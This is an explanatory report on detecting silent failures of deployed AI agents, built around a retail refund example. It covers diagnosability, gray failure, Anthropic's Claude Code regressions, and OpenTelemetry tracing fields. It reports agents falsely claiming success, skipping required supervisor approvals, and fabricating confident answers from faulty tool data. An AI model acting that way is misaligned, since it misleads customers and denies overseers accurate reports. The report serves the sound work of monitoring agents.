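# Observing the failures of deployed AI agents, and guaranteeing performance against a measured baseline

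## What it means for an agent's failure to be observable

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment service, and acting on the results. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each step. In a January request for information, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes such systems as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions" that affect the real world. An agent's failure is observable to the extent that people can tell from the agent's records that it happened and why. Observability is harder to achieve for agents than for most software because an agent can do the wrong thing while every component works.

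A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final state. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) divide a run into three phases: the system interprets the request and sets up a plan, then it reasons and calls tools, and after the last step the result either serves its purpose or does not. They point out that completing a task does not imply succeeding at it. For example, a coding agent can finish a build process normally and leave behind a program full of bugs.

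Suppose an online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a week, and its human team gets 4% of them, or 400, wrong. The retailer wants to give the work to an agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund rules, calls the payment service and writes a reply. The retailer can tell whether the agent would make fewer than 400 mistakes a week only if somebody can count its mistakes.

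### Failure by outcome

Programmers are used to software that throws an exception where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which can fail silently, so that a bad decision early in a run may have no visible consequence until many steps later. A failure is therefore better defined as a run whose outcome violates what the task or its limits required, whether or not anything raised an error. Ordinary web services already need this kind of definition. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, gives the example of a shop that is online 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them.

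Three refund runs show the range.

In the crash, the order database does not respond, the program throws an exception, and the run stops before any money moves. The log contains an error, and an engineer gets an alert.

In the underpaid refund example, the retailer owes the customer $80. The agent requests a refund of $8 from the payment service, the service accepts the request, and the agent writes that the $80 is on its way. No component has malfunctioned. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an airline agent reported a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this pattern false success, and it accounted for nearly half of the failed runs on the study's simulated airline and retail desks.

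In the unapproved refund, company rules require a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200. The retailer owes the customer $240, and the agent pays it without asking for approval. This run also counts as a failure, even though the customer received the correct amount, because following the approval rule was part of the task. The rule exists to stop false claims, and an agent that skips approval for a valid claim will also skip it for a false one.

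Checking only the final state cannot reveal this last kind. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call it corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They looked for it in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that gives full marks when the run ends as the task required. In one run, the agent rebooked a customer onto the correct flights. The customer had asked to use a certificate, but the system refused it, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking again, although the rules required explicit confirmation before any financial action. The benchmark scored the run as a success. Across three models released in 2025, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes contained at least one violation.

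That range includes misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden actions. In the airline cases, actions against policy made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. A language model flagged the runs, and Cao and colleagues then read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. That check doesn't show how many violations the model missed. Even if we discount the range generously, it leaves a large class of failures that comparing final balances would not reveal. To find them, the researchers had to compare four kinds of record: the rules the agent worked under, the data its tools returned, the actions it took, and the messages it sent.

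### Monitoring and observability

A monitor is a rule, statistical test, model or person that reads records and decides whether to raise an alarm. Every monitor checks for a condition that someone fixed in advance, such as more than 1% of payment calls returning an error in the last hour. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a handbook for software engineers, describes the usual practice, in which developers try to predict the ways a system could fail, set thresholds, and watch for those failures.

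Observability is the extent to which records can answer questions about a run, including questions nobody had thought of when it took place. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term in 1960 for control systems, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. The handbook applies the term to software and concludes that traditional monitoring no longer works. It acknowledges that it was written by people who sell observability tools, so that conclusion should be treated with some caution, but the distinction between monitoring and observability is sound. OpenTelemetry's practical test is whether developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. The basic record is the trace, which links the steps of one run together with their inputs, results and timing.

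A gap in an agent's records is usually permanent. An engineer who finds that last month's traces lack the payout amounts can start recording them today, but cannot recover the old ones by rerunning the requests, because the agent may take a different path each time.

A failure can be observable even when no monitor checks for it. For example, payout amounts can sit in a ledger for months without being compared with the amounts due. An underpaid refund is then observable but still a silent failure, meaning one whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. In other cases, a monitor runs around the clock, but the records it checks lack the information needed to detect the failure.

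Official usage is broader. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a NIST report, defines monitoring to include "any type of measurement", continuous or not. It counts a system as post-deployment once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a refund agent that handles 2% of live requests already qualifies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column applies them to the refund desk.

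| Category | NIST's question | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do customers receive the amount due? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does the payment service respond, and how fast? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do customers understand why they got a partial refund? |
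| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer talk the agent into refunding an order that never existed? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Did a supervisor approve each refund above $200? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does the agent refuse some groups of customers more often than others? |

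The crash belongs under operational monitoring, the underpaid refund under functionality, and the unapproved refund under compliance, though the authors concede that the categories overlap.

The scheme came out of a literature review and three workshops. NIST staff began with 23 papers and drafted a taxonomy, partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts. They held the workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report puts the total at over 250. Two reviewers coded the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers. Operational and compliance monitoring took up the smaller shares of both the statements and the papers. The results are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't show which monitors work, because nobody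 tested any. The literature search also closed in June 2025, before much of the present work on agents existed.

### Diagnosability

Control engineers working on heating systems in the 1990s gave "the records suffice" a precise meaning. A valve in such a system can stick open or shut where nobody can see it, and the few sensors may be nowhere near it. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability to describe whether an operator can detect such a fault from the sensors alone. The property belongs to the theory of discrete-event systems, which describes a machine as a sequence of distinct events, only some of which leave a record. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) defines a single fault as diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence of it with certainty within a bounded number of later events.

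In symbols, let *L* be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, and let *P* be the operation that deletes every event the records do not capture. A fault *f* is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, for every sequence *s* ending in *f* and every continuation *t* of at least *n* events,

every *ω* in *L* with *P*(*ω*) = *P*(*st*) also contains *f*.

A failure is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, once *n* more events have followed the failure, no failure-free run could have produced the same record. To refute diagnosability, one must show that, however large *n* is, some run that continues for at least *n* events after the failure has the same record as a failure-free run.

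The crash passes this test because its record shows an exception and then the run ending without a reply to the customer, and no healthy run leaves such a record. In the underpaid refund example, the company logs which tools the agent called and whether each call went through, but not the amounts the agent sent to the payment service.

| Event | Failure-free run | Failed run | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
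| Order lookup | $80 due | $80 due | Yes |
| Call to payment service | Accepted | Accepted | Yes |
| Amount paid | $80 | $8 | No |
| Message to customer | "$80 refunded" | "$80 refunded" | Yes |
| Ledger closes for the day | Closed | Closed | Yes |

With the third row deleted, the two columns are identical, and waiting longer does not separate them. No monitor can diagnose the failure, because a monitor has only the record to work from. If the record also includes the amount paid, taken from the payment service, the failure becomes diagnosable, because no failure-free run combines $80 due with $8 paid. A one-line check comparing the amount due with the amount paid would then catch every case.

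The added record does not help detect the unapproved refund. Until the company also records approvals, a run in which the supervisor agreed over the phone looks the same as one in which nobody asked the supervisor. Diagnosability depends on both the failure and the record, so it makes little sense to call an agent observable without specifying which failures.

The source of the record also matters. If the "amount paid" were copied from the agent's own message, both columns would show $80. The heating engineers faced the same problem and treated broken sensors as faults in their own right.

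The definition is strict because it covers every continuation, so a signal that arrives only sometimes does not make a failure diagnosable. Some customers who receive $8 will complain, but others will not check their statement. The definition also assumes a system that never stops producing events. A refund run ends, so what follows it, such as the closing of the ledger or a monthly audit, has to count as its continuation. Later researchers loosened the requirement of certainty and developed probabilistic versions, which suit agents better.

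The set *L* poses a larger difficulty. Engineers can write down a finite model of a boiler, a pump and a valve, and Lafortune and colleagues recount how two groups found efficient ways to search such a model by taking two copies of it and looking for a pair of runs with the same record, one faulty and one not. Nobody has a finite model of a language model that can write any sentence and call tools in any order. We therefore cannot fully prove diagnosability for agents, except for narrow failures that show up as a mismatch between two reliable records. Disproving it is still easy, because anyone who can describe two runs like those in the table has shown that a record is missing, and can do so before the agent handles any requests.

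Recent research on agents uses the word in a looser sense. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that injects faults into tool calls, model calls, safety filters and messages between agents, and compares methods for finding those faults from the traces. A method can score low on such a test because the trace lacked the decisive fact or because the method overlooked a fact that was there, and a better monitor can fix only the second problem.

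### Measures of a monitor, and the baseline

Even when the record contains enough information to identify failures, monitors vary in how accurately they do so. A monitor's detection rate is the share of real failures that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs, or of healthy monitoring periods, on which it raises an alarm. Suppose the refund agent also fails on 4% of requests, so that a week holds 400 failed and 9,600 healthy runs, and a monitor flags 300 of the failed runs and 192 of the healthy ones. The detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. But only 61% of the 492 alarms are real, because healthy runs far outnumber failed ones, and the staff who review the alarms will spend more than a third of their effort on refunds that were handled correctly.

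Time to detection is the time between the start of a failure and when someone who can act on it learns of it. It is measured in clock time, unlike the *n* of diagnosability, which counts events, and it includes any time an alarm goes unread. If an agent handles about 1,430 refunds a day and a fault makes every tenth one wrong, each day of delay adds about 143 wrong refunds.

Some monitors are LLM judges, which are language models that score another system's output or trace, as in the study of corrupt success. Judges can assess things a fixed rule cannot, such as whether a reply misstates the refund policy, but they also make errors.

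A baseline is the measured performance of a stated alternative on comparable tasks, here the human team's 4% failure rate. Participants in the NIST workshops said that current practice falls short in setting baselines and has too few trustworthy labels showing which outputs were correct. Without such labels, the comparison can be badly wrong. If the agent fails on 6% of requests and half of those failures go uncounted, the retailer will see 300 of the agent's 600 mistakes a week. Because the human team makes 400, the retailer will replace it with an agent that makes more mistakes.

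## Failures that raise no alarm

Engineers knew of failures like the underpaid refund long before anyone deployed an AI agent. Large computer systems often fail their users while every automatic check passes. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this pattern from experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and its definition fits agents well. Language models make the problem worse because they can turn an internal error into a fluent, false message that the user has no reason to doubt.

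### Gray failure in cloud systems

A cloud system usually detects broken machines by heartbeat. Each machine sends a short signal at regular intervals, and if the signals stop, the system restarts or replaces the machine. This works only if a broken machine stops sending signals. If the part of a program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, the system counts the machine as healthy even though customers get no service from it.

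In one kind of Azure incident, some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent on shared hardware) had severe network trouble, for example because of a driver bug. The repair program still received their heartbeat signals, because a helper program on the same hardware collected them over an internal channel that did not use the broken connection. No repair started until a user reported the problem.

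Huang and colleagues define a gray failure in terms of a system that provides a service, the "apps" that use it, an observer, and a reactor. An app can be a program or a person. Inside the system, the observer collects information about the system's health, and the reactor makes repairs based on the observer's reports. A gray failure occurs when the system appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer. They call this difference differential observability.

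| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **User finds it healthy** | No failure, or a fault too small to matter yet | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **User finds it unhealthy** | Gray failure: no repair starts | Ordinary failure, such as a crash: repair starts |

Many gray failures move through this table over time. A program that gradually uses up its memory starts in the upper left cell, moves to the lower left when users notice the slowdown, and reaches the lower right when it crashes. The observer's mistaken view can also cause damage. In one Azure incident, a bug hid the fact that a storage server was running out of capacity. The storage manager kept sending the server data until it crashed, then restarted it and sent more. When the system finally retired the server, its load shifted to the others, which began to fail in the same way.

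"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on first-hand experience rather than a count. It recommends measuring something close to what users experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers, because a system cannot track how every customer uses it.

The underpaid refund fits the lower left cell only once the customer has checked a bank statement. Until then, the customer believes the message saying that $80 is on its way, so both the user and the observer find the system healthy. Huang and colleagues do not count that cell as a failure. If failure is defined by outcome, however, the run failed when the agent paid $8. A false message can therefore prevent the user's complaint, which is the one signal that gray failure leaves intact.

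### Errors that turn into plausible text

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wei Wu (2026) calls a system "fail-plausible" if it turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false. Wu, an independent researcher, studied a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gathered material, processed it with language models, and sent the user the results through messaging apps. The system had 4,286 unit tests, each a small program that tests one piece of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior.

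One night the assistant reported a crisis that did not exist. Wu reconstructed how it happened:

1. A nightly job was working through about 290 notes. It asked a language model to extract noteworthy signals from them, and would then ask a model to find connections among those signals.
2. Some text copied from the web contained a malformed character. The code that was writing the request to the model broke off at that character and left the request incomplete.
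3. The program that forwards requests to the models rejected this one with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function printed the error to the same output channel from which the job collected the model's answers. The job stored the error text as if it were a set of signals.
5. The second model call received error messages where it should have received findings. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the website where developers share AI models.
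6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

All the tests kept passing. The failure was observable throughout, because the stored signals contained the words "HTTP Error 400", but it went unnoticed because nobody had a reason to look there. The operators later added several defenses, but Wu credits one small change with stopping the failure, which was redirecting log messages to a separate error channel.

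Wu places three more incidents in this class. In one, the assistant had stored a system alert in its chat history, and 36 minutes later it answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the Mac's privacy settings. In another, a digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in an internal list of changes. In the last, a model call failed and a backup script filled a weekly review with leftover headings, then recorded that a model had written it. No language model invented anything there, which leaves three incidents as evidence of model fabrication.

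Three incidents show that models do this, but not how readily. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured this by breaking tools while four agents worked on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. In 2,100 runs, they introduced a fault at a chosen step and compared the final answer with the known correct one. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact.

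The agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs when a broken tool returned plausible but incomplete data, compared with 15% when it refused permission. After a refusal, they admitted failure in 78% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. To isolate the effect of the returned content, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. In that test, the agents fabricated in 35% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16% after a plain refusal.

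In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds on it. Instructing the agent never to invent values cut fabrication from 17% to 14% overall but did not reduce it for incomplete data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent cannot report missing data that it has not noticed is missing. At the refund desk, if an order lookup showed only one of three returned items, the agent would refund that item and tell the customer that the matter is settled. None of the four models tested is among the strongest now available, so the exact rates may not hold for newer agents.

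### Twenty-two silent incidents

Wu's study covers the eight weeks from 9 April to 2 June 2026. It includes the 22 incidents that reached the live system, went through a period of failure while every automated indicator was green, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted them by mechanism instead of by the job in which they occurred, because the same mechanism turned up in unrelated jobs and one defense could then cover all of those jobs.

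| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: correct code meets unexpected behavior of the operating system | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A digest failed two days running with the message "Bad Gateway"; three programs had each dropped part of the real cause, an exhausted usage quota |
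| Fabrication | 4 | The platform crisis |
| Omitted step or blinded diagnosis | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, though the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. The 13-hour case began when the assistant finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file whose name happened to be reserved by the underlying software for a control function. Because the file was no longer empty, the software instructed the model to reply with only an acknowledgment code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. The user wrote to the assistant for 13 hours and got no reply, even though each part worked as designed.

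In the 60-day case, the Mac's security settings blocked both the scheduled jobs and the operators' diagnostic tools from the external disk. The tools returned empty output, which the operators' software recorded as normal. The operators worked through six wrong explanations before they found the refusals in the operating system's log. Wu concludes that a failure goes unnoticed for longer the further the fault is from anything that observes it, and that the complexity of the code matters little.

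People found about 70% of the incidents by reading what the assistant sent them and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. This figure is rough, as Wu describes the shares as qualitative and gives other routes of discovery only as "high" or "rising". The share for unit tests is near zero because faults they caught never became silent incidents and so were not counted. Wu also acknowledges that this operator may have been unusually attentive.

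A person reading the output can notice a missing message as well as a wrong one, which matters for attempts to automate the reader. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program built to do this, but 16 of 24 labeled incidents had left no text for it to judge.

### Causes, and an audit of the checks

Nearly every incident had causes at three levels. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from seeing it. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the misdirected logging, and the concealer was the lack of any check that the finished digest matched its sources.

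Wu argues that repairing only the trigger achieves little, because there will always be another malformed character, while the amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and are part of the system's design. In one case the operators added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. In the underpaid refund, the trigger is whatever made the agent write 8 instead of 80. Comparing the amount due with the amount paid removes the concealer and works just as well for triggers nobody has thought of.

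The operators also audited their checks against the first 15 incidents. They asked whether the checks in place before each incident could have caught it, and whether the guards they added afterwards would block the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The existing checks would have prevented it | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| The existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 | 13% |
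| The new guards block a recurrence at least by half | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| The checks missed it because none covered that kind of problem | 12 of 15 | 80% |

Wu concludes that audits protect against the return of known failures but do not predict new ones. However, much of the zero is due to selection, because an incident that the checks caught in time would have had no silent phase and would not be among the 15. The 87% is also lenient, because the operators wrote the new guards after seeing the incident and then judged the guards themselves. The 80% is more informative about checks in general. In those 12 cases, more careful upkeep of the existing checks would not have helped, because nobody had imagined the problem. Upkeep was also a weakness, since 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months.

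All these figures come from one assistant on one computer over eight weeks. Its two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Wu discloses that Claude also helped write the incident analyses and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident records are public, so others can check the counts, though classifying an incident still requires judgment.

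The list of incidents also leaves out every failure that was still undetected when the study closed. Wu later reported one in which two jobs had stored empty notes for about five months while recording success each time. The operators discovered 327 of these notes on 28 September 2026, so the fault must have begun around the end of April, during the study's eight weeks. The 60-day maximum therefore covers only failures found by June, and this longer one was already under way by then.

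### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has far more engineers and users than Wu's assistant, but it still got worse in the spring of 2026 without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models; the models themselves had not changed.

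| Change | Released | Undone | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
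| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Less wordiness | Worse code |

The three changes passed Anthropic's tests for different reasons. Anthropic knew that the first change, to medium effort, slightly reduced quality. It told users about the change but misjudged how much they would mind, so this was a poor trade-off rather than a silent failure in the strict sense.

The second failure raised no alarm. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and the staff's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it hard to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7, then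 the newest model, found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but the previous model did not.

Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in idle sessions than in fresh ones. Even a thorough test can miss a bug if testers and users work differently.

Anthropic had tested the instruction to keep replies short internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. Only during the investigation did the company run a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time to measure its effect. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both models it was run on. A drop that small is easy to miss in a test but can cause many mistakes at scale. If it meant three percentage points at the refund desk, an agent that had been wrong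 on 4% of requests would be wrong on 7%, and its mistakes would rise from 400 to 700 a week.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. The company began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its staff and evaluations did not at first reproduce what users described. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers had canceled their subscriptions by the time Anthropic published its findings. In its report, Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the faults.

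InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The user, Stella Laurenzo, found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away. The causes Anthropic identified fit these symptoms, although Anthropic did not confirm every claim in her audit. Such evidence exists because programmers watch the agent work and keep the files. But a refund agent runs in an automated pipeline, where, as another user quoted by InfoQ pointed out, nobody sees a drop in quality until several tasks later.

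### Anthropic's 2025 report on degraded responses

Much the same had happened the summer before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run the company's models. The first, starting on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. The second, starting on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Engineers exposed the bug when they removed an older workaround that had been hiding it, because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

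Anthropic ran benchmarks, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups before everyone else. The evaluations still missed the decline, partly because the model "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", which hides the fault from a test that scores only the final answer. Engineers often could not examine the failures they needed to see, because the company's privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported. Although complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with the traffic change made that day.

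A fault can be rare among requests and common among users. If a share *p* of messages goes wrong at random, a user who sends *m* messages meets at least one bad answer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

With *p* at 0.8%, this reaches 30% after 45 messages. About 30% of Claude Code users did have at least one message misrouted, but the formula is only a rough guide to their case because the share of misrouted messages changed over time and a user who had been misrouted once was likely to be misrouted again. An evaluation that averages over requests barely changes, even though the failure affects nearly a third of users.

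Complaints are hard to interpret, however. When Willison shared an early notice of the trouble in August 2025, he remarked that complaints about declining models are often unfounded. The notice described a 56.5-hour degradation in one model and said a second was also affected. The full report, weeks later, described three faults, the first of which had begun almost three weeks before the period in the notice. A company would waste much of its effort if it investigated every complaint, but it would respond late if it waited for complaints to accumulate, as Anthropic did twice.

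After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Those measures did not prevent the following spring's regressions, which arose in a different layer, the product software around the model. Similarly, in Wu's audit, guards built after one failure did little against the next new kind.

### What the cases can show

In each case the automatic checks measured something other than what the user received. Azure's heartbeats travelled over a channel that still worked, Wu's tests covered pieces of code but not the finished digest, and Anthropic's evaluations left out the conditions or tasks in which the agent had got worse. The checks measured those things accurately, so running them more often would not have helped.

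Users also discovered the failures in these cases, but refund customers are less likely to do so. Wu read the same digests every day, and programmers spend hours a day with Claude Code, so they could compare today's output with last month's. A refund customer typically deals with the agent once, and one who receives $70 instead of $80 might assume that the retailer charged for return shipping.

Case studies cannot show how common silent failure is, because they begin with failures that somebody found. Suppose 20 customers a week complain of being underpaid. If half of underpaid customers check their statements and complain, the agent underpaid 40 people that week. If one in twenty does, it underpaid 400, which is as many mistakes as the human team makes in total.

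Benchmarks avoid this difficulty, since researchers can check every run against the right answer, but their results vary widely with the setting. Advani found that false claims of success were common among failed runs at the simulated airline and retail desks but made up only 3% of them at a telecom desk, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. As a share of all runs, false claims were about 10% at the airline and retail desks and 0.4% at the telecom desk. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, they made up 76% of the failed runs in which the agent reported a status. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, or 17%, on two collections of tasks chosen for their relevance to security. None of these figures is an estimate for a deployed agent, whose tasks, tools and customers will differ.

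To test how often tools supply bad data that misleads agents, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success code and a wrong result. Typically the database ignored the filter and counted everything, and one count was 691 times too large. The opportunity for silent failure is therefore widespread, though the study does not show how often agents make these mistakes in ordinary use.

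An estimate for the refund desk requires the share of runs that meet such a fault and the share of those that end in a confident wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues measured the second share at 38% for incomplete data. At that rate, if 2% of the 10,000 weekly requests run into incomplete data, about 76 customers a week get a wrong result presented as correct. At 0.2%, about 8 do. The published experiments give only the second share, and for other tasks and models. The retailer has to find the first in its own records of what its tools returned.

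## What to record while an agent works

The retailer can learn how often its tools return incomplete data only if the refund agent's software stores what the tools return. Engineers call the code that writes these records instrumentation, and they have to decide what it will store before anyone knows which failure to look for.

### The trace of one refund

In the underpaid refund, the retailer owed $80 and the agent paid $8. A trace stores this run as a tree of timed steps, called spans. The whole run is the root, and each step sits below the step that started it.

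```
Refund run                              0.0–9.4 s
├─ Model call: read the request         0.1–2.0 s
├─ Tool call: look up the order         2.0–2.3 s
│  └─ Order service: database query     2.1–2.2 s
├─ Model call: apply the refund rules   2.3–5.1 s
├─ Tool call: issue the refund          5.1–6.0 s
│  └─ Payment service: create refund    5.2–5.9 s
└─ Model call: write the reply          6.0–9.3 s
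```

When the request arrives, the agent's program opens the root span and gives the run a random number, the trace ID. It opens a new span for each model or tool call and closes it when the call returns. When the program contacts the payment service, it sends the trace ID in a header of the web request, and the payment service records the same ID on its own span. Without the shared ID, the retailer would have to guess from times and amounts which entries in the two logs belong together.

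The timings above look healthy. To find the fault, an engineer needs the fields stored with each step.

| Field | In this run | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | The same version | Whether the provider switched models |
| Version of the agent's code and of its instructions | Code 41, instructions 17 | Whether failures began with a release |
| Tool arguments | Order 5521, $8.00 | What the agent asked the tool to do |
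| Raw tool result | Accepted, refund R-903, $8.00 | What came back before any program shortened it |
| Permission used | Refunds up to $200 without approval | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| Cost | 6,200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), 3 cents | Whether runs are getting longer or repeating steps |
| Shared identifiers | Trace ID, order 5521, refund R-903 | Which entries in other systems belong to the run |

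To find where a mistake began, an engineer needs a record of every step's input and output. Suppose an order lookup returns $80 and the payment call asks for $8. The mistake arose in the model call between them. If the lookup had returned $8, the same payment would point to the order service instead.

The instructions need their own version number. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, the models had not changed, so traces that stored only the model's name would have looked the same before and after each faulty release.

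### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If one service stores the model's name under "model" and another under "llm_name", a search for either name misses the other service's records. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes standard field names, called semantic conventions. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

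OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields of an agent's run by how strongly it asks for them.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, model provider |
| Required under a condition | Agent version, conversation ID and requested model, if available; error type, if the operation ended in an error |
| Recommended | Model that answered, tokens used, reason the model stopped |
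| Opt-in | Messages sent to the model, system instructions |

Software can follow this list exactly and still not record the $8. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* put the arguments of a tool call inside the model's output message, and recording message content is opt-in. The error type would also be missing, because no operation in the underpaid refund ended in an error. None of the required or recommended fields records an approval or a price in money, so the retailer has to add those itself.

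The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry Graduation Sets Stage for AI Observability* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry as a whole has reached "graduated" status, the highest maturity level at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it. But its conventions for generative AI still have the status "Development", so names can change. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at the old address, says the project no longer maintains that copy. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

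Companies are already building on them. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) describes a feature that Anthropic released in public beta in October. The feature sends traces of Claude-based agents to a customer's own monitoring tools in OpenTelemetry's format.

Because OpenTelemetry's conventions are unfinished, field names can become inconsistent during upgrades. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation written for version 1.36.0 or earlier keep using its old field names unless a developer switches on the new ones. Two services that handle the same refund can therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name will return nothing from the older service. Before launch, the retailer should read the raw traces of a few test refunds, field by field, and pin the version of the conventions it uses.

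### Reports, tool results and final states

A complete trace may still not show whether the customer got the right amount, because its entries come from different sources. In its message, the agent reports what it did. The tool results are what other programs returned to the agent. The payment ledger and the customer's account show what happened to the money. In each of these four runs, the retailer owes $80.

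| Run | Agent's message | Payment service's answer | Ledger and bank a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | $80 refunded | Accepted, $80 | $80 paid |
| Underpaid refund | $80 refunded | Accepted, $8 | $8 paid |
| Returned payment | $80 refunded | Accepted, $80 | $80 sent back, because the customer had closed the card |
| Double payment | $80 refunded | No answer in time; second attempt accepted, $80 | $160 paid |

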